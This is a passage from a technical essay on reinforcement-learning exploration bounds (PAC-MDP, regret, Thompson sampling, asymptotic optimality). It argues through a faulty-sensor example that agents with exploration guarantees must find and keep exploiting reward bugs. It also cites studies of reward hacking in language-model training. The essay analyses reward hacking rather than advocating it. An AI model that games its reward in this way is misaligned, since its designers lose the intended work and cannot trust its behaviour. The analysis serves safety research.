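Strehl and colleagues build an MDP out of such bandits. All but two of its states are separate bandit problems, and after each choice the agent passes through one of the remaining two states and lands in a bandit at random. In each bandit, one action pays 0.5 + ε every time. Every other action pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, except that at most one of them may pay out with probability 0.5 + 2ε. If that exception exists, the safe action is a mistake. The agent can find out only by trying the others about 1/ε² times each, and what it learns in one state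 is no help in the next. The number of poor steps is therefore at least of order

(SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ)

With ten states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 9,200, ignoring the constant. The proof assumes that the algorithm never randomises and that, after each step, it changes its policy only for the state it has just visited. Strehl and colleagues make both assumptions to simplify the analysis and expect the bound to hold without them.

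Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, remove both assumptions. For every algorithm they find an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, the number of poor steps is at least

c₁ · SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(c₂/δ)

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. Most of their hard MDP is again a bandit, in which one action has a slightly better chance of leading to a state that pays well for a long time. The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from a waiting state before the choice. The agent learns nothing there and can do nothing wrong, but if it is going to choose badly when it leaves, its policy is already worth too little, and every step of the wait counts as poor.

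In Lattimore and Hutter's setting, the agent knows every state's reward in advance but not where its actions lead, and this uncertainty alone forces it to explore. The two environments in the argument can therefore differ in a transition instead of a reward.

With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their lower bound is about 2 million steps before the constants and the logarithm, a thousandth of the 2 billion for MoRMax. They also give an optimistic algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if each action has at most two possible next states and the algorithm knows which they are. So for this narrower class of problems, no other rule for choosing actions could much reduce the number of steps spent exploring in the worst case.

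### How many tries a given environment requires

Minimax bounds show that some environment in the class is hard, but the one the agent is in may be easier. In 1985, Lai and Robbins began a line of work that gives a separate lower bound for each environment. These bounds apply to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every environment of the class. This condition excludes, for example, an algorithm that always plays arm 1, because its regret is proportional to T whenever another arm is better.

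Suppose the best arm pays out with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.4. The alternative M′ is an environment in which the second arm pays out slightly more often than the best. In M, after n tries, the agent will have seen the second arm pay out about 40 percent of the time. The same record could occur in M′, but it is less likely there by a factor of about e^(−n·kl), where

kl(p,q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

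measures how much evidence an average try provides. If the agent gives up on the arm after seeing this record, it will also give up in M′ with a probability of about e^(−n·kl), and then lose a little on nearly every remaining play. To stop that loss from growing like a power of T, the agent must keep the probability down to about 1/T. This takes about ln(T)/kl tries. The exact statement, as Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) give it in *Thompson Sampling*, is that the expected number of tries of any inferior arm a, divided by ln T, is in the limit at least 1/kl(μ_a, μ*), where μ_a and μ* are the payout probabilities of that arm and of the best one.

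Here kl(0.4, 0.5) is 0.0201 and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the agent must try the worse arm about 686 times in a million plays. In a billion plays, the figure rises only to about 1,030. An arm that pays out 10 percent of the time needs about 38 tries in a million plays, because its record soon becomes very unlikely for an arm that pays out more than half the time. The agent never stops trying the worse arm, but it does so in a shrinking fraction of its plays.

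These figures are leading terms for very large T. Garivier and colleagues show that regret at first grows almost in proportion to time, while the agent plays all the arms about equally, and becomes logarithmic only in a final phase that many applications never reach. In one of their simulations, with six arms that rarely give a reward, an algorithm's regret stays well below the asymptotic lower bound unless T is extremely large. So 686 is a rough guide to how much checking to expect, and it could be too high for any particular run of a million plays.

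In 1997, Burnetas and Katehakis extended the result to MDPs for agents that know the rewards. *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) extends it to unknown rewards. The paper compares the real MDP with "confusing" ones, which look the same to an agent that takes only optimal actions but have different optimal policies. For an agent with no prior knowledge, the paper proves that it is enough to consider confusing MDPs that differ from the real one at a single state-action pair, as M and M′ do. Each inferior pair then has its own minimum number of tries, which is ln(T) divided by the evidence that one try gives against the most similar confusing MDP.

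Ok and colleagues assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. This assumption fails in the ten rooms, where an agent that always works never sees room 2. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2021) drops the assumption. Its bound is the solution to an optimisation problem, which is to find the least regret from a set of visits that would distinguish the real MDP from all the confusing ones, counting only visits that some policy could make.

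The last condition can make a large difference. In one example, the states form a binary tree and the agent walks from the root to a leaf. Only one action at one leaf has a positive average reward. With 1,023 states and two actions, the bound is at least 100 times higher than it would be if the agent could jump to any state. Checking a leaf takes a whole episode, as does checking the faulty sensor.

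A second example shows a limit on what the agent has to learn. Tirinzoni and colleagues keep the original reward ε in the left half of the tree and add a reward κ, at least twice as large, in the right half. Once the agent has estimated every reward to within κ/2, it can dismiss the left half without finding out where ε is or whether it is real. The required exploration then depends on κ, not ε. The agent has to try a state-action pair only often enough to rule out that it beats the best alternative, and doesn't need to know its exact value.

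These logarithmic bounds are vacuous in the ten rooms because a single reading of the sensor distinguishes M from M′ with certainty. The agent therefore doesn't have to keep checking as time goes on, but it still has to check once, as the derivation above shows.

### Thompson sampling and other methods without optimism

Thompson sampling is the best-known method that explores without optimism. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. The agent starts with a probability distribution over each arm's expected reward and updates it after every play. Before each play, it draws one value for each arm from the current distributions and plays the arm with the highest value. The probability that it plays an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is the best, given the evidence so far.

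Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the standard proofs for optimistic algorithms don't work for Thompson sampling, because they need the best arm's rating to stay above its true value almost always, and a random draw falls below that value about half the time. They still prove that, when each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling's regret matches the Lai and Robbins bound as T grows. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a worst-case regret bound of order √(NT ln T) for N arms.

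Thompson sampling has these guarantees, so the two-world argument applies to it too. A bandit is a problem with one-step episodes, so H is 1. With two arms and a million plays, the chance that the agent has never tried an arm whose average reward would be 0.1 higher than the other's is at most about 5 percent, ignoring the constant in the regret bound. In practice, the agent tries the arm almost at once. If it starts by treating every success probability as equally likely, its draw for an untried arm is uniform between 0 and 1. That draw beats the draw for an arm whose success probability is well established as 0.5 about half the time. After ten failures in a row, the chance of drawing a value above 0.5 falls to 1 in 2,048 per play, but it never reaches zero.

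Explore-first is a cruder algorithm that plays every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the one with the best average. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls its performance during the first phase "terrible", but proves that its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It achieves this guarantee by trying every arm at the start, including arms that turn out to be worthless.

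DEL (Directed Exploration Learning), Ok and colleagues' algorithm, comes closest to exploring only as much as necessary. It estimates the MDP from the data so far, computes how many tries each state-action pair would need if the estimate were right, and explores only pairs that have had too few. Under some technical conditions, its long-run regret comes as close as desired to their lower bound. Even DEL must still explore a pair while a confusing MDP remains in which that pair is part of the best policy.

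### Knowledge that removes the need to try

The argument fails if M′ is not in the class, because the guarantee then doesn't cover M′. An algorithm can leave the pair untried and still meet the guarantee, even if it would do badly in M′. Garivier and colleagues make this explicit for bandits, where their lower bound for an arm is void if every payout distribution the class allows for that arm has an average no higher than the best arm's. For the same reason, R-max never tried a pair that an admissible upper bound had ruled out.

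Knowing the best achievable return can also be enough. Garivier and colleagues report that, in some bandit problems, an algorithm that already knows the best arm's average reward can keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it plays. Once it has good evidence that an arm reaches that average, it has no reason to keep checking the others. In the ten rooms, an agent that knew the best return was 0.5 could stop exploring as soon as it had worked for a full episode. The class would then contain only buildings where nothing yields a higher return than work, which excludes M′.

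Less direct knowledge can also help. If the agent knows that similar actions in similar states have similar results, trying one state-action pair gives it evidence about similar pairs. Ok and colleagues show that the required exploration can then stop growing with the number of states and actions.

All such knowledge has to be about the implemented reward. Designers who are sure the sensor works could use the reward they intended for room 10 to exclude the faulty building from the class. An algorithm with a guarantee for the remaining buildings could then ignore room 10. If the sensor is faulty, the guarantee does not cover the building the agent is in, and the agent may keep doing the work its designers wanted.

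## Which reward bugs must the agent find, and which may it miss?

Now suppose the sensor in room 10 is faulty. An agent whose guarantee covers this building has to find the fault, because otherwise it loses 0.5 of implemented reward in every episode. It would lose the same amount if it found the fault but didn't exploit it. An agent that reported the fault and went back to work, as a person could, would therefore violate its guarantee.

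### The consequence and its conditions

Take an environment that contains a reward bug with gain Δ, and an agent that learns in it with an algorithm that has an exploration guarantee. The guarantee forces the agent to find the bug and keep using it if four conditions hold:

1. Some policy can reach the bug from the start in the time available.
2. The gain Δ is larger than the tolerance ε.
3. The environment, with the bug in it, belongs to the class that the guarantee covers.
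4. The run is long enough.

The second condition implies the first, because a bug that no policy can reach has a gain of zero. A regret bound has no tolerance, so any positive gain is enough, although a smaller gain requires a longer run.

For an algorithm whose expected regret over K episodes is at most R(K), two limits follow:

- The probability that the agent has not used the bug by the end of episode K is at most (R(K) + H)/(KΔ), by the derivation in the previous section.
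- The expected number of episodes in which the agent follows a policy that never uses the bug is at most R(K)/Δ, because each such episode adds at least Δ to the regret.

Similarly, a PAC-MDP guarantee implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, there are only polynomially many steps at which the agent follows a policy that avoids the bug and loses more than ε in value by doing so.

If we set the constant to 1 and drop the logarithms, the usual rate for an environment whose rules are the same at every step of the episode is R(K) = √(H²SAK). For the ten rooms, with H = 10, S = 10 and A = 2, this is about 44.7√K, or 44,721 after a million episodes. Since Δ is 0.5, the chance that the agent has still not found the sensor is then at most about 9 percent, and on average it leaves the sensor alone in at most about 9 percent of episodes. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and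 Moitra, 2021) allows the rules to differ from step to step, which gives the larger rate quoted earlier for UCBVI, about 141√K. The larger rate raises both bounds to about 28 percent.

Both 9 percent limits come from the same allowance of regret. If 9 percent of runs never found the sensor, those runs would use up the whole allowance, and the agent would have to set off the sensor in every episode of every other run.

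Using the bug occasionally isn't enough either. By the first step of the same derivation, a policy that uses it with probability q in each episode still loses at least Δ − Hq. In the ten rooms, the loss is exactly 0.5(1 − q) if the agent works in all the other episodes, so an agent that set off the sensor in half of the episodes would still have an average regret of 0.25 per episode.

### What low regret costs the designers

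An episode that ends at the faulty sensor contains no work, so its intended reward is 0 instead of 0.5. The limit on episodes that avoid the sensor is therefore also a minimum on the intended reward lost:

| Episodes | Largest expected share that avoid the sensor | Smallest expected share of intended reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 89% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 91% |
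| 100,000,000 | 0.9% | 99% |

A better algorithm, with a smaller R(K), loses more intended reward.

The size of this loss depends on what the agent gives up to use the bug. If the fault added 0.5 to one of the agent's work steps, the agent would use the bug in every episode and lose no intended reward. But Skalse and colleagues prove that their negative result holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the implemented reward. Except in the trivial cases, some change from one of these policies to another raises the implemented return and lowers the intended return.

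### Bugs that are worth too little

Suppose work yields a reward of 0.095 per step instead of 0.05. An episode of work then yields 0.95 and the sensor still yields 1, so the gain from using the sensor falls to 0.05. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 that always works never takes a poor step, so it satisfies its PAC guarantee without going near room 10. Dann and colleagues count MBIE, MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning among the PAC algorithms that eventually stop improving. If such an algorithm has settled on working when it stops improving, it will never find this bug.

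Under a regret bound the agent must still find the bug, but the run has to be about a hundred times longer, because R(K)/(KΔ) depends on Δ√K. The 9 percent limit then takes 100 million episodes. Uniform-PAC also removes the exemption, since it covers every tolerance at once. For Dann and colleagues' UBEV, the number of episodes more than ε below optimal is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S}

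At ε = 0.05 this is 800 million in the ten rooms, before constants and logarithms.

Even a bug with a large gain can escape a PAC algorithm with probability δ. Dann and colleagues prove that some risk of this kind is unavoidable. No algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound at a small enough ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even with only two slot machines. A finite PAC bound requires the agent to eventually stop trying a slightly worse machine. If the better machine has a run of bad luck, the agent may give up on that one instead and lose reward on every later play.

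A large error can also have a tiny gain because the agent can hardly ever reach it. Suppose the door into room 10 opens for one push in a million. Walking there earns about a millionth of a point per episode, so the agent does better to work. In general, if no policy reaches a bug with probability above p, the bug's gain is at most Hp. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state significant if some policy reaches it with at least a chosen probability, and their algorithm ignores the other states. For a final tolerance of ε, they need a threshold of ε/(2SH²). In the ten rooms with ε = 0.1 this is 0.00005, so the agent may ignore any state that it can't reach more than once in 20,000 episodes. It may still reach such a state by accident in a long run.

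### Bugs that pay less than the work

If the sensor pays 0.3 instead of 1, its reading is still wrong by 0.3, but the gain is zero because work earns 0.5. The agent can't learn this without trying the sensor. R-max with m = 1 walks to room 10, records 0.3 and never goes back. The exploration bonuses of UCBVI and UCRL2 contain the logarithm of the time elapsed, and Dann and colleagues note that this makes both algorithms try every action in every state infinitely often. They would keep returning to the sensor for as long as the run lasted, at ever longer intervals.

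Sometimes the agent doesn't need to visit room 10 even once. Suppose the sensor again gives a reward of 1 and work gives 0.12 per step, or 1.2 per episode. The agent can reach room 10 only in time for the last step, and one step can't give more than 1, so nothing it might find there could beat working.

This conclusion depends on the assumed maximum reward, Rmax, being right. Suppose a fault in the sensor's software makes it report 1,000. The gain is now enormous, but the environment is outside the class the theorems cover, where rewards are between 0 and 1. R-max's behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties. If it prefers "right" between two untried actions, it sets off the sensor in the first episode, receives 1,000 and returns in every later episode. If it prefers "back", it takes that action on its first visit to room 10. It then calculates that "right", the only untried action left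 there, is worth at most 1, and works from then on.

UBEV would not exploit the fault even after finding it. When it plans, it caps its estimate of any single reward at 1, so it values the sensor at 1 and chooses the 1.2 from work. The cap is meant to tighten the estimates, not to guard against faults, and it would not prevent the agent from exploiting the original bug, whose reward is exactly 1.

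Designers who want the theorem to apply can set Rmax to the largest number the reward channel can carry. Strehl and colleagues note that any known bounds will do, because the rewards can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. But if the maximum is 1,000, rescaling also divides ε by 1,000. R-max's bound contains 1/ε³, so the 200 billion steps calculated earlier become 2 × 10²⁰.

### Bugs that depend on something outside the state

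The theorems also assume that the reward for an action depends only on the current state and the action. The CoastRunners loop meets this assumption if the state includes the boat's position and which targets are present. With that information in the state, the reward for each hit doesn't depend on how the boat got there, even though exploiting the bug takes a sequence of actions.

Now suppose that the sensor in room 10 gives a reward of 1 only in an episode that follows a full episode of work, and 0 otherwise. An agent that alternated between working and walking would average 0.75 per episode, compared with 0.5 for only working. R-max with m = 1, breaking ties in favour of "back", first tries the sensor in episode 8, straight after an episode of exploration. It gets 0, marks the state-action pair as known and never returns. R-max therefore misses a gain of 0.25 per episode, but this doesn't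 violate its guarantee, because no MDP whose states are the ten rooms describes this building.

The designers could bring the bug back into the class by recording in the state whether the agent spent the entire last episode working. That would double the number of states to 20. If the reward depended on which of the last ten episodes the agent had spent entirely on work, it would need 10,240 states.

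Some algorithms have guarantees for wider classes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) deals with rewards that depend on history through a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far. For each observation, its exploration stage replaces the real reward with one that is 1 for reaching that observation and 0 otherwise, and learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible. The algorithm ignores observations that no policy reaches often enough to matter. A guarantee of this kind covers history-dependent bugs if an automaton of the assumed form can describe them.

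Something the agent can't observe may also affect the reward. If the sensor misfires at random in 30 percent of episodes, its average reward is 0.3, and the theorems apply. But if it works for 10,000 episodes and then breaks, the environment has changed, and theorems for fixed environments no longer apply. If R-max has already tried the pair m times, it will never register the change. UCBVI keeps returning to every action and would eventually read the broken sensor, though we can no longer use its regret bound to predict when.

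### Runs that end too soon

An agent also misses any bug it hasn't reached when training stops. When R-max breaks ties in favour of "back", the agent gets only as far as room 8 in five episodes. If designers stopped the run there, the agent would never have seen room 10.

In practice, training nearly always stops before the theorems' guarantees apply. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, argues that PAC-MDP algorithms explore too much, and that in many problems nobody can guarantee near-optimal behaviour within the agent's lifetime. He adds that the studies proposing such algorithms have rarely tested the versions covered by their proofs. Most of those that report experiments tune the free parameters, which makes the algorithms faster but removes the guarantee. Because the bounds are so loose, an agent whose training stops early may still have found the bug, but we can't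 tell from the theorem whether it has.

Work on language models, whose training comes with no such guarantee, also finds that the time to discovery varies a great deal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes how soon a model begins to exploit a bias in its reward from how much it gains afterwards. Exploitation began at step 68 with one bias and at step 478 with another. It tended to begin later when using the bias had little to do with completing the task properly. *SimHack* (2026) finds, in 325 training runs on coding tasks, that when cheating takes hold depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat.

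### An upper bound that is false

When the designers gave the agent a correct upper bound U, it went straight to the faulty sensor. Suppose they instead derive U from the reward they intended. They believe room 10 is worth nothing, so an upper bound of 0.4 on the value of entering it, or of taking any action there, seems generous to them.

The agent explores rooms 2 to 9 as before, since it has been told nothing about them. When it first reaches room 9, it chooses "back", which is untried and might be worth 2, over "right", which it rates at 0.4. After that, it estimates that another trip would earn at most 0.4, while work earns 0.5, so it does the work its designers wanted and never enters room 10.

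This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee holds only if U is admissible. Here U is below the true optimal value in implemented reward, which is 1 for entering room 10 with one step left, and the agent's regret in implemented reward grows by 0.5 per episode indefinitely. The advice protects the designers' interests by preventing the agent from learning to maximize implemented reward.

Golowich and Moitra treat the same failure as a defect to repair. Their algorithm receives a prediction of each action's value, which can be wrong. If the predictions are right for every action except the best one, whose predicted value is far too low, an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction will choose the second-best action forever. Predictions derived from the intended reward have this error whenever a bug is worth exploiting, because the predicted value of exploiting it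 is too low.

For slot machines, the repair is to ignore the predictions for an initial fraction λ of the plays and explore optimistically. If "work for an episode" and "walk to the sensor" are two machines that give rewards of 0.5 and 1, with predictions of 0.5 and 0.4, an agent that trusts the predictions loses 500,000 in reward over a million plays. With λ = 0.01, the agent explores for the first 10,000 plays and finds the sensor. Its regret bound is of order √(TA/λ), or about 14,000, however bad the predictions are. If the predictions never underestimate the best machine or overestimate the other, the bound is √(λAT), or about 141, compared with about 1,400 for an agent with no predictions. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. A smaller λ makes better use of good predictions but protects less against bad ones.

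Advice can also speed up exploration without limiting what the agent eventually finds. In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Transferred Knowledge* (2013), an agent starts with action values from another task. Even when the correspondence between the two tasks is highly inaccurate, the method needs no more samples than the underlying algorithm and ends near the optimum. Such an agent would find the sensor whatever its designers had told it. Designers' advice can keep an agent away from the bug only if its algorithm relies on the advice without checking it.

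If room 10 contained a real prize that the designers had overlooked, the agent would miss that as well. The protection also fails if room 10 starts to look better than work. If the value of work fell to 0.03 per step, an episode of work would earn 0.3, less than the 0.4 that the bound allows for room 10. The agent would then try room 10, receive 1, and return every time. A bound of 0.6 would have failed from the start. The designers don't need to know where the bugs are, but to be safe from unknown ones, they need to set a bound on every route away from honest work that is lower than the return from that work, which means telling the agent most of what it was supposed to learn.

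Probabilistic prior beliefs can fail in the same way. Kawaguchi observes that misleading priors can break the guarantees he studies, and that an agent that plans optimally according to its beliefs may permanently ignore some state-action pairs.

The designers could also lock the door to room 10. The agent would behave as it does under the false bound, but it could not reach the bug, so the guarantee would remain true of the part of the building it can explore. The lock would also keep the agent out if the value of work fell. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) similarly proves that its algorithm is PAC-MDP and, with high probability, safe throughout training. A lock or safety rule protects against a bug only if it covers the bug's location.

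### What a completed run shows about the bugs that remain

Suppose the designers use an algorithm with the regret bound above to train an agent for a million episodes in a building they haven't inspected, and they see that it worked in at least 90 percent of the episodes. If the building contained a bug with a gain of 0.5, the expected share of episodes that avoided it would be at most 9 percent, so the probability of seeing 90 percent or more would be at most 0.0894/0.9, or about 10 percent. After 100 million episodes, the bound would be about 1 percent. A long run of honest behaviour under a guarantee is therefore evidence that the building contains no large bug of the kind the guarantee covers. The same behaviour from an agent that explores by tossing coins would be much weaker evidence.

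The evidence doesn't extend to bugs that a larger bug conceals. Suppose "back" in room 9 also has a fault and gives a reward of 0.7. An agent that uses it has one step left for work and earns 0.75 in total. While the sensor in room 10 gives a reward of 1, this second bug has a gain of zero, and the agent has no reason to use it except to learn its reward. Once the designers repair the sensor, the second bug's gain rises to 0.25, and an agent with the same guarantee must find it in a new run.

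To look for concealed bugs before making repairs, the designers would need data on more than the best policy. The reward-free method of Jin and colleagues collects such data. The agent first explores without any reward, learning for each state a policy that reaches it as often as possible. It then gathers enough data to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward function that anyone supplies later. In the worst case this takes about S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward function, which is a factor of ten in the ten rooms. The explicit bound is far larger, of order

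H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε

up to logarithms, or about two trillion episodes at ε = 0.1, although 20 episodes are enough when outcomes are fixed.

Jin and colleagues note that the same data are enough to learn the reward if the agent records it as it explores. The record would include the sensor in room 10 and "back" in room 9, whether or not either was worth exploiting. The designers would still have to compare each entry with the reward they intended.

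## What changes where mistakes are permanent, and would a weaker promise avoid the bugs?

A mistake in the ten rooms can ruin at most one episode, because the agent starts the next one in room 1. Many real mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car that has crashed can't make up for it by driving well afterwards. Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming either that the agent restarts regularly or that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. A trap is a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave.

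In a version of the building with a trap, the agent runs forever instead of in episodes. "Right" in room 10 still gives 1 but now also takes the agent back to room 1, so walking to the sensor earns 0.1 per step on average, while work earns 0.05. "Back" in room 5 drops the agent into a cellar, where every action gives 0 and none leads out. If R-max breaks ties in favour of "back", it takes that action the first time it reaches room 5, since both actions there are untried. It then stays in the cellar and never reaches room 10.

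### Which guarantees survive a trap

Regret bounds no longer hold when mistakes can be permanent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the standard example, which comes from earlier work by Hutter. In one environment, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent must choose before it has seen anything, and it can't reverse its choice. Either action gives a regret of m after m steps in one of the two environments, and choosing by coin toss gives an average regret of m/2 in both. No algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps over a class that contains both environments. The argument that a low-regret algorithm must find the bug is still valid for such a class, but no algorithm can guarantee the low regret it assumes.

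A PAC-MDP guarantee still holds where mistakes are permanent, because it measures the agent's performance only from its current state. In the cellar every policy is worth zero, so no step there counts as poor, and R-max meets its bound. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call this an apparently unavoidable problem for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. Measuring only from the current state also weakens what the guarantee implies about bugs. The earlier argument assumed that avoiding the sensor loses the agent at least Δ in value from every state, which is false in the cellar. The guarantee now implies only that the agent either tries the sensor or ends up in a state where avoiding it loses almost no value.

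Leike describes a condition, weaker than the usual form of ergodicity, that restores the regret bound. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy, while another is optimal from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onward shrinks to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, and with a suitable discount function, an agent whose expected shortfall from the optimal value vanishes in the long run also has regret that grows more slowly than time. The converse is false. Suppose an agent plays a slot machine that pays nothing at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plays one that always pays 1 at every other step. It loses only 20 units of reward in a million steps, but at each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, so the shortfall never vanishes.

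### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter set out what one can still ask for when the environment may contain traps and need not be an MDP. Their class consists of all deterministic environments whose rules a computer program could carry out, and later work adds random ones. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are rescaled to the same range. Write h for everything that has happened so far. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

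V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as time passes. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero, which permits serious errors for ever as long as they become rare. Both definitions start from the agent's present position, so an agent in the cellar is optimal. Neither sets a deadline.

Even this is hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable, and that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly so. The second result holds because an environment can run the agent's program and reward only the actions that the program doesn't choose. Agents that randomise can do better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists three agents with a guarantee over all computable environments,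 including random ones. Two of them, a version of Thompson sampling and an agent called BayesExp, are weakly asymptotically optimal. The third, Inq, is strongly so under ordinary discounting. All three are idealisations that keep a probability for every computable environment.

### The Try Everything lemma

Cohen and colleagues prove that strongly asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, over and over. The proof needs one condition on the real environment, called No Heaven, which says that the agent's value never approaches 1, so no course of action gives near-maximal reward for ever. Then, for any computable policy, any number of steps m, and any checkable situation that keeps recurring, such as "the agent is in room 4", the agent will with probability 1 follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

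Like the argument about the two buildings, the proof uses two environments that look alike, but the second is more extravagant. We start with a single action, "back" in room 4.

1. Suppose the agent keeps passing through room 4 but takes "back" there only n − 1 times and then never again.
2. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the n-th "back" in room 4, and from then on gives the maximum reward for ever. A program could carry out this rule, so ν belongs to the class.
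3. The agent never takes the n-th "back", so it sees the same things in ν as in reality and behaves the same way.
4. Whenever it stands in room 4 in ν, it is one action away from a value of 1. By No Heaven its own value stays below 1 by some margin. The shortfall therefore never vanishes, and the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal in ν after all.

For longer sequences, the proof is by induction on the length m. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 actions infinitely often, it is one action away from heaven infinitely often. A similar lemma holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents in situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

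The difference comes from the size of the class. When the class contained only MDPs with fixed outcomes, the agent could give up on the sensor after one reading of 0. The class of all computable environments always includes one in which the next reading leads to unlimited reward, and even a thousand readings of 0 don't rule it out.

### Whatever can happen either happens or stops being possible

An event is accessible infinitely often if some computable policy, started from some recurring and checkable situation, brings it about within k steps with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent makes this attempt infinitely often. The chance that n separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, that is about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand attempts. So the event happens with probability 1 unless it becomes inaccessible first, which is the main theorem.

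Cohen and colleagues conclude that in a dangerous environment, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself. Leike had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent has to explore every trap, because the trap might hide treasure, so it either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal. One of the later paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

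Suppose the event is "the agent sets off the faulty sensor". With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either sets it off or loses access to room 10. This covers more bugs than a regret bound does, because the event doesn't have to increase the agent's reward. The covered bugs include a sensor that reads 0.3 when work earns more, a fault hidden behind a bigger one, and a fault that depends on what the agent did long before. The same result applies to the event "the agent sets off the sensor at least a hundred times", so the agent keeps coming back for as long as it can.

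The theorem does not establish that the agent will use the bug regularly. That depends on whether using it is the best option from the agent's current position. If it is, asymptotic optimality requires the agent to use it. There is also no limit on how long the agent may take to discover the bug.

The second branch of the theorem is also a real possibility. Suppose each burst of exploration has a 1 percent chance of reaching the sensor first and a 3 percent chance of ending in the cellar first. The agent then has only a 1 in 4 chance of finding the bug before the trap. Otherwise it never uses the bug, but it also stops doing the work, so the designers gain nothing.

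The No Heaven assumption excludes one important kind of bug, a sensor that gives the maximum reward at every step forever. Allowing such a sensor hardly changes the conclusion. As long as the agent can easily reach it, the optimal value is close to 1, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to match that value, which it can do only by using the sensor or something else that gives as much reward. Cohen and colleagues add that the three known agents try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

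### A Bayes-optimal agent may stop looking

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior probability for each environment it considers possible, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than exploring loses. Cohen and colleagues work through a case where this makes the agent stop exploring.

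The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 for ever, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i ≥ 0 in the second. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

If the agent never tries action 1, it gets 0.5. If it tries it once, at step 0, there is a probability of 1/4 that i is 0, and then it can have 1 for ever. Otherwise it loses one step and gets 1/2 afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

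0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so a single test is better than none. Suppose instead that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability of "for ever" rises to 102/103. A further test is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failed test at step 9 is already enough to end exploration.

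If action 1 is "read the sensor" and the sensor breaks at step 1,000, the Bayes-optimal agent never finds the bug, while an asymptotically optimal agent does. The Bayes-optimal agent would also miss a real prize that appeared at step 1,000. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it.

A Bayes-optimal agent's prior strongly affects what it misses. Leike describes a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent sticks to a given policy as long as its expected future reward stays above some small threshold, because it believes that any deviation leads to hell. With a suitable dogmatic prior, an agent in room 1 would work forever. But the designers would have to write that prior, and the effect can disappear when the agent considers a narrower class of environments. If it considers only ergodic MDPs and looks further ahead as it ages, the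 Bayes-optimal policy is itself strongly asymptotically optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent also doesn't avoid bugs as such, and it goes to the sensor if it expects more reward there.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

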